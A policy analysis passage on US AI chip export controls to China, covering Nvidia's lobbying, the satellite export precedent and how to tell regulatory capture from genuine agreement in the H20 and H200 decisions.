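The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text. Their leaders and committee chairs negotiate this text mostly in private and can drop a provision without a separate vote.

Nvidia led the lobbying to remove the act, with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). On 3 December Huang met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that the act would hurt the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. The final text came out on 7 December without the act. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

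Nvidia did not win completely, because a month later BIS required H200 exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, which is similar to what the act would have required. But BIS can change that rule at any time, and only the government can enforce it, not the private parties Nvidia had worried about.

Nvidia's disclosure filings show how quickly its lobbying grew.

| Year | Nvidia's reported federal lobbying |
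|---|---|
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $5 million |

The 2025 figure is still small for a company of Nvidia's size. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. The filings cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they do not show how much Nvidia spent on defeating the GAIN AI Act. They are also a poor measure of influence, because Huang's meetings with the president cost the company very little.

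The same kind of effort was less successful in 2026. House and Senate leaders agreed to include the three remaining chip bills, and the last approval needed was from Scott, whose committee oversees export controls in the Senate. He gave it on 3 December, before chairing Huang's hearing. The Business Times attributes the change to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance. It also links to a report on a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

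### The satellite precedent

Congress has removed a technology from the Commerce Department's control before. In the 1990s American companies wanted to launch their communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and each launch needed government permission. The State Department controlled many of the satellites as military goods. Commerce controlled others and was more sympathetic to exporters. In 1996 President Bill Clinton moved the rest of the commercial satellites to Commerce, against his secretary of state's recommendation. The satellite maker Hughes had lobbied for the change, and its chairman, Michael Armstrong, also led the president's advisory council on exports.

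In January 1995 a Chinese rocket failed and destroyed a Hughes satellite. Hughes shared its findings with China after a Commerce official cleared this without consulting the Defense or State Departments. In February 1996 another Chinese rocket crashed with a satellite made by Loral. Insurers wanted an outside review before covering more launches, so Loral led one, and the review committee sent its findings to China without a licence. The companies wanted safer launches for their satellites, but rockets and long-range missiles use similar technology, and Pentagon analysts concluded that the disclosure had harmed national security.

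Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. In February 1998 Clinton approved another Loral satellite for launch in China while the Justice Department was investigating the company, even though prosecutors had warned that this could weaken their case. Republicans suspected that the donations had bought favourable treatment. Schwartz and the White House denied it, and Justice Department investigators found no evidence of a corrupt exchange.

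In October 1998, before the investigations had finished, Congress used the defence bill to return control over satellite exports to the State Department, with effect from March 1999. Loral settled its case in 2002 for $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled theirs in 2003 for $32 million.

The satellite industry later argued that the change had cost it much of its market. State treated even small satellite parts as weapons, including those going to close allies, and European companies began to advertise satellites without American parts. By the industry's figures, American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent a decade later. The collapse in demand after the telecoms boom and improvements by European manufacturers also contributed to the decline, but Congress eventually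 accepted much of the industry's argument. A defence bill signed in January 2013 allowed the president to move satellites back to Commerce. He moved most commercial satellites in 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

The satellite precedent supports strict rules on chip sales to China more than it supports moving all chip licensing to another department. Much of the commercial damage came from controls on sales to friendly countries, where the security benefit was small. European manufacturers could also replace American satellites fairly quickly, while Huawei did not have enough chips in 2026 to replace Nvidia's even in China. The State Department has no duty to promote exports, so it might review sales more sceptically than Commerce. But its secretary also works for the president, and moving the licences there would not have stopped Trump from approving sales of the H200.

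### Where this check is weak

Congress has the same trouble with technical facts as BIS does. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

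Both statements could be true, since a method that is easy for Nvidia might be hard for a smaller chipmaker. But lawmakers who read only the association's letter would have got a much worse impression of the technology than Foster did. Few of his colleagues could have asked the same questions, and Congress closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. Congress could require companies to answer technical questions in writing and pay government laboratories to test the answers.

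Members also need money for their campaigns, and companies on both sides of the chip debate can supply it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group whose aims include strict chip controls. That was about four times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025. Donations and lobbying work differently, so comparing the two sums doesn't establish which company had more influence, but lawmakers who resist Nvidia may still face pressure from the AI industry.

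Congress tends to act when a scandal makes a subject hard to ignore. The case for location checks was much the same in May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, as in December 2026. The news that changed the politics was largely about Huang's private life. Without that embarrassment, his company might have kept the bills out of the defence bill for another year, even if just as many of its chips had reached China.

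Congress can also be too slow to update a law as chips change. BIS revised its 2022 chip limits within about a year. If Congress had written those limits into law, Nvidia could have kept selling the H800 until both chambers agreed on a new definition. The satellite law stayed in force for more than a decade after the industry began to complain about it. The 18-month minimum for the Blackwell ban partly avoids this problem. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, when newer chips may have made Blackwell less important. Congress could also let BIS tighten the limits at any time but require a vote to loosen them. Officials could then respond quickly to a new chip, and a company that wanted an exemption would have to make its case in public.

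## How to tell capture from agreement

A company sometimes gets what it wants from an official because its argument is right. In other cases, the official may want the same result for a different reason, such as a trade deal. People who accuse officials of regulatory capture often ignore both possibilities and treat the company's gain as proof.

### Stigler's theory

The American economist George Stigler started the modern debate in 1971 with his article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). One of his examples was the state licences that keep newcomers out of an occupation. Many people had assumed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures.

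The theory depends on who has a reason to follow a decision. Suppose a decision would earn a chipmaker $5 billion and cost the public $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. The chipmaker could sensibly spend $100 million to get the decision, while nobody would go to Washington to save $29. Officials therefore hear mostly from the company, even though the public loses twice as much as the company gains. People notice a security risk even less than a higher price, because they aren't charged for it.

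Chip policy only partly fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. The industries he described wanted regulation because it kept competitors out, but Nvidia wants less regulation. Both sides also include well-organised companies, since AI developers and cloud companies can gain from tight controls, and the theory gives no way to predict which side will win.

Stigler's proposal to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects is a bigger problem. Almost every policy benefits someone, so anyone who looks for a winner will usually find one. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 benefited Huawei, so by Stigler's method we would infer that Huawei had captured the US Commerce Department.

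### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. They want anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

1. A statement of the public interest that is specific enough for others to challenge and possibly disprove.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused a substantial part of the move.

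They compare a motive for capture to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him.

A document that seems to reveal capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would gradually take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. A leaked Nvidia email predicting that officials would come to agree with the company would have the same weakness.

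The standard may be too demanding. Carpenter and Moss's best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited competition between airlines until Congress abolished it. They admit that even in this case the proof of the industry's role is incomplete. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* concludes that probably no case meets the standard without controversy, largely because people disagree about what the public interest is.

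One solution, which Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, is to define the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. This is of limited help with chips, because both sides of the H200 debate can quote the Export Control Reform Act. Under the Act, the government is to restrict exports that would add significantly to a hostile country's military potential, but Congress also wrote in it that national security requires American companies to be competitive in global markets.

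### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between degrees of capture. Suppose export controls free of industry influence would have a net benefit to the public of 100. If lobbying reduces that to 60, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the controls. If lobbying reduces it to minus 10, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off if the government abolished the controls or replaced both them and the agency that runs them.

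Whether capture is weak or strong depends on the harm to the public. Officials could do everything a company asked, and the capture would still be weak if the resulting rule was better for the public than no rule. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

If Nvidia captured chip policy in 2025, it was probably weak capture. The controls still kept Blackwell chips out of China after the H200 decision, so abolishing the controls would have given China much more computing power. Someone who thinks the controls mainly help Huawei would disagree, but would want to abolish them even if no company had ever lobbied.

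### Political donations and tariff exemptions

There are too few large chip decisions, and too little public information about them, for a good statistical test. Researchers have run such tests on other kinds of government permission.

In 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions product by product. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the applications with little outside oversight. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent. They compared the decisions with each company's political spending, relative to its size, in the 2016 election cycle. Companies did not foresee the tariffs in 2016, so they could not have spent the money to escape them.

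The table shows how the chance of approval changed when political spending rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies' spending typically differs from the average.

| Type of spending | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | Up 3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | Down 3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | Up 2.15 percentage points |

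The increase for Republican donors is large. It would raise an average company's chance of success from 14.6 per cent to about 18.5 per cent. The decrease for Democratic donors is better evidence of favouritism. Lobbying can help a company simply by giving officials useful information, but donating to Democrats does not make a company's information worse. The lobbying result is also less reliable, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for each company's number of employees. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics influenced the process but did not completely control it.

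Fotak and colleagues then ran the same test on 14,671 requests for exemption from tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department, which handled these requests, published them and let anyone object, and an inspector general monitored its work. Here political spending made no difference to whether requests were approved. The better oversight may explain this, but Commerce also approved almost 89 per cent of the requests, which left less room for favouritism.

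Chip licensing is secret, like the process that went wrong, but it is run by the department that ran the cleaner process. This suggests that publishing applications and reasons could matter more than moving licences to another agency. However, Nvidia makes so many of the chip applications that nobody can compare it with hundreds of similar companies, and the Defense, State and Energy Departments also review chip licences. The study also covers a single administration, as its researchers acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute, though that was the first term of President Trump, who later approved the H20 and H200 sales.

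The researchers found no sign that companies that donated to Trump's inauguration won more exemptions. This is a reason not to assume that Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom bought a decision.

### Patent examiners and their later employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tested whether officials favour companies they might want to work for. Examiners at the US patent office decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications, often for much higher pay. The study matched about 1.02 million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired them. The office allocates applications almost at random within each technical group, so an examiner could not pick the best applications from a favourite firm.

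Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 per cent) higher for firms that later hired them. The lower figure in each range adjusts for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was.

An examiner who simply admires a firm might approve its patents and later accept a job there, with no wish to please anyone. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests for this. Examiners who later left were also more generous, by about 5 percentage points, to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. The examiners never joined these firms but might have hoped to. The favouritism towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The study also found unusually direct evidence of harm to the public. Other inventors cited the patents granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often,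 which suggests that examiners had let weaker inventions through.

This can happen without anyone offering an examiner a job. The researchers do not recommend banning such moves, because a ban could discourage good people from joining the patent office. Results from other agencies also differ. The researchers cite a study in which law firms defending companies against the US financial regulator tended to hire its tougher prosecutors.

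The study gives auditors a reason to check where BIS's former licensing officers now work and how they treated those employers' applications while at BIS. But there are far too few cases for a reliable statistical test, and nobody assigns chip applications at random. Patent examiners decide almost alone because their supervisors rarely have time to check their work, while several departments can review a chip licence. The study also has little bearing on Trump's H20 and H200 decisions, because he was not seeking a job at Nvidia.

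### The test applied to the H20 and the H200

To apply Carpenter and Moss's standard, we need a statement of the public interest that does not depend on what Trump decided. A reasonable one is that the United States should not sell China large amounts of computing power that China cannot get elsewhere, unless the United States gains something worth more than the harm. Supporters of the sales could challenge this, for example by showing that Huawei has plenty of unsold chips.

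| Question | Evidence for capture | Evidence against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Did the H20 decision depart from the public interest? | Officials had restricted the chip three months earlier because of the supercomputer risk | The chip was weak for training, and Washington wanted Chinese magnets in return |
| Did the H200 decision? | The chip was far more powerful, and Huawei had nothing comparable | The rule capped exports and set security conditions |
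| Did Nvidia try to change the policy? | Huang argued for sales in person, and Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sharply | Lobbying is legal, and Huang may believe his argument |
| Did Nvidia cause the H20 decision? | Trump agreed during an Oval Office meeting with Huang | Huang had made the same case in April and lost |
| Did Nvidia cause the H200 decision? | Huang met Trump five days before the announcement | Trump had his own political and trade aims |
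| Was there a pattern? | Trump relaxed the controls twice in five months | Nvidia's newest chips stayed restricted |

The evidence that the H20 decision departed from the public interest is mixed. The evidence is stronger for the H200 decision, because a large share of the computing power on offer was beyond what Huawei could supply. Nvidia clearly tried to change both decisions.

Whether Nvidia had the intent that capture requires depends on how strictly you read the standard. Carpenter and Moss write at one point that an industry must "actively and knowingly" push policy away from the public interest. On that reading, a chief executive who sincerely thought his sales were good for the country could never capture anyone. This seems too strict, because people easily come to believe what is profitable for them. It makes more sense to ask whether the company intended to change the policy, and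 Nvidia did.

The hardest part is causation. Huang's lobbying may have changed Trump's mind, or Trump may have had other reasons to allow the sales.

### Other explanations

Trade bargaining is the best explanation of the H20 decision, given the timing of the talks over magnets, but it explains the H200 decision less well.

Trump may also have wanted to protect the stock market. Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis that linked his support for Huang to his attention to share prices. That motive fits Huang's reinstatement in November 2026, when AI shares were falling, but it fits the chip decisions poorly, because American shares were near record highs in both July and December 2025. Sales to China were also too small to matter much to investors. Even in the quarter to October 2026, sales of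 H200-family chips to China were only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

If a president protects Nvidia because he worries about share prices, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, since he would have that reason even if nobody from the company lobbied him. The public could still lose as much as it would from capture, and rules on lobbying would not help.

A sincere belief in spreading American technology is the most plausible explanation of the H200 decision. Raw Story reports that Trump and Lutnick were receptive to Huang's argument about dependence on American technology, while Marco Rubio and Scott Bessent were more worried about the risk. AMD got the same policy for its comparable chip, although its chief executive had a much lower profile in this debate. That suggests Trump accepted an argument about chips in general and was not just doing Huang a favour.

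But the argument changed as the products did. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. Five months later Trump allowed sales of the H200 there, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell. Officials may have had good reasons to go further, but they published no estimate of how much more dependence the better chip would create.

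Sincere belief does not rule out capture, since an official can believe something mainly because a company was the only one to explain it. To tell capture from agreement, we would need to know whether Trump would have reached the same view after an equally long conversation with someone who knew Huawei's production and had nothing to sell. There is no public record of such a conversation before either decision.

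On the public evidence, the H20 decision looks more like a trade concession than capture. The H200 decision is a more plausible case of weak capture, but nobody has shown that Trump would have decided differently without Nvidia.

### Decisions that hurt the industry

The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip led to a $4.5 billion charge for the company. An agency that Nvidia controlled would not have imposed it, and would probably also have allowed Blackwell sales. These decisions are good evidence against complete control but weaker evidence against partial influence, because the H20 restriction lasted only about three months and a company can have a lot of influence without getting everything it asks for.

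Raw Story reports that in November 2026 the administration kept stricter controls that Huang's allies had opposed for months. By then the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed had made leniency embarrassing, so the decision is weak evidence of how much influence Nvidia had in 2025.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against another large AI company. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the law. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Miller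 (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Three days after the order, the government had not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration had created a de facto licensing system for AI models under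 a framework that was still secret.

The episode is strong evidence against the idea that the AI industry as a whole controls the Commerce Department, but we can infer much less from it about Nvidia. Nvidia and Anthropic are opponents on chip policy, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Helping Nvidia while punishing Anthropic would fit the pattern that Fotak and colleagues found, in which officials rewarded supporters and penalised opponents. But there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the order, and a real security concern would explain it just as well.

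### Did AI developers or philanthropies capture the earlier policy?

Some of Nvidia's defenders make the opposite accusation, that AI developers and the foundations close to them captured chip policy under President Biden. This fits Stigler's theory better in one way, because controls that hold back Chinese competitors resemble the barriers to newcomers he described.

The foundations could capture policy even without a profit motive. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists can do so if they care more about something, such as safety, than the general public does and manage to impose that preference.

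The dates weaken the accusation against the developers. When BIS issued the first AI chip controls in October 2022, OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, Anthropic had not released a product and DeepSeek did not exist, so the developers had little business to protect. By January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, they had much more at stake, and Anthropic supported strict controls. But that rule also limited the supply of chips to many countries where American developers might have wanted to build data centres.

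The best evidence of capture by the foundations is that several staff of the research centre that Open Philanthropy helped to set up joined the Biden administration. This shows that people with such funding had an opportunity to influence the policy, but not that officials would have chosen differently without them. Officials with no apparent ties to these foundations reached similar conclusions. Trump's first administration cut Huawei off from many chips made with American technology in 2020. His second administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and, although it announced the end of the diffusion rule a month later, kept the main limits from 2022 and 2023.

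The accusation therefore has less support than the one against Nvidia over the H200. There is no clear departure from the stated security aim, and no known meeting at which a developer or donor asked for a rule and got it. But the Biden administration did not publish its internal advice either, so its records deserve the same scrutiny.

### Signs an observer can check

Nobody can read an official's mind, but some differences between capture and agreement leave evidence.

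| What to look at | A sign of capture | A sign of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| When the argument appeared | Officials adopted it after the company asked for a decision | Their own analysts had written it down earlier |
| How far the argument goes | It expands to cover each new product | It also rules out some sales the company wants |
| How similar companies fare | The one with the best access gets better terms | Competitors with less access get the same terms |
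| How officials treat dissent | They overrule analysts without a written answer | They answer the objections in writing |
| Who makes the mistakes | Errors nearly always favour the company | Errors go both ways |
| What happens when a prediction fails | The policy stays the same | Officials change it |

Each sign can mislead. For example, a company may raise a good argument that officials had missed, and two competitors can get the same terms because they lobbied together. A pattern across several decisions is more convincing than any single decision.

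Congress could already check some of these signs by comparing BIS's approval rates for Nvidia and AMD and reading what the Defense, State and Energy Departments wrote about the applications. The last sign takes longer to check because someone first has to make a prediction. Officials who say that H200 sales will keep Chinese developers on American chips could say now how much of the Chinese market Huawei would have to win by the end of 2027 to prove them wrong.
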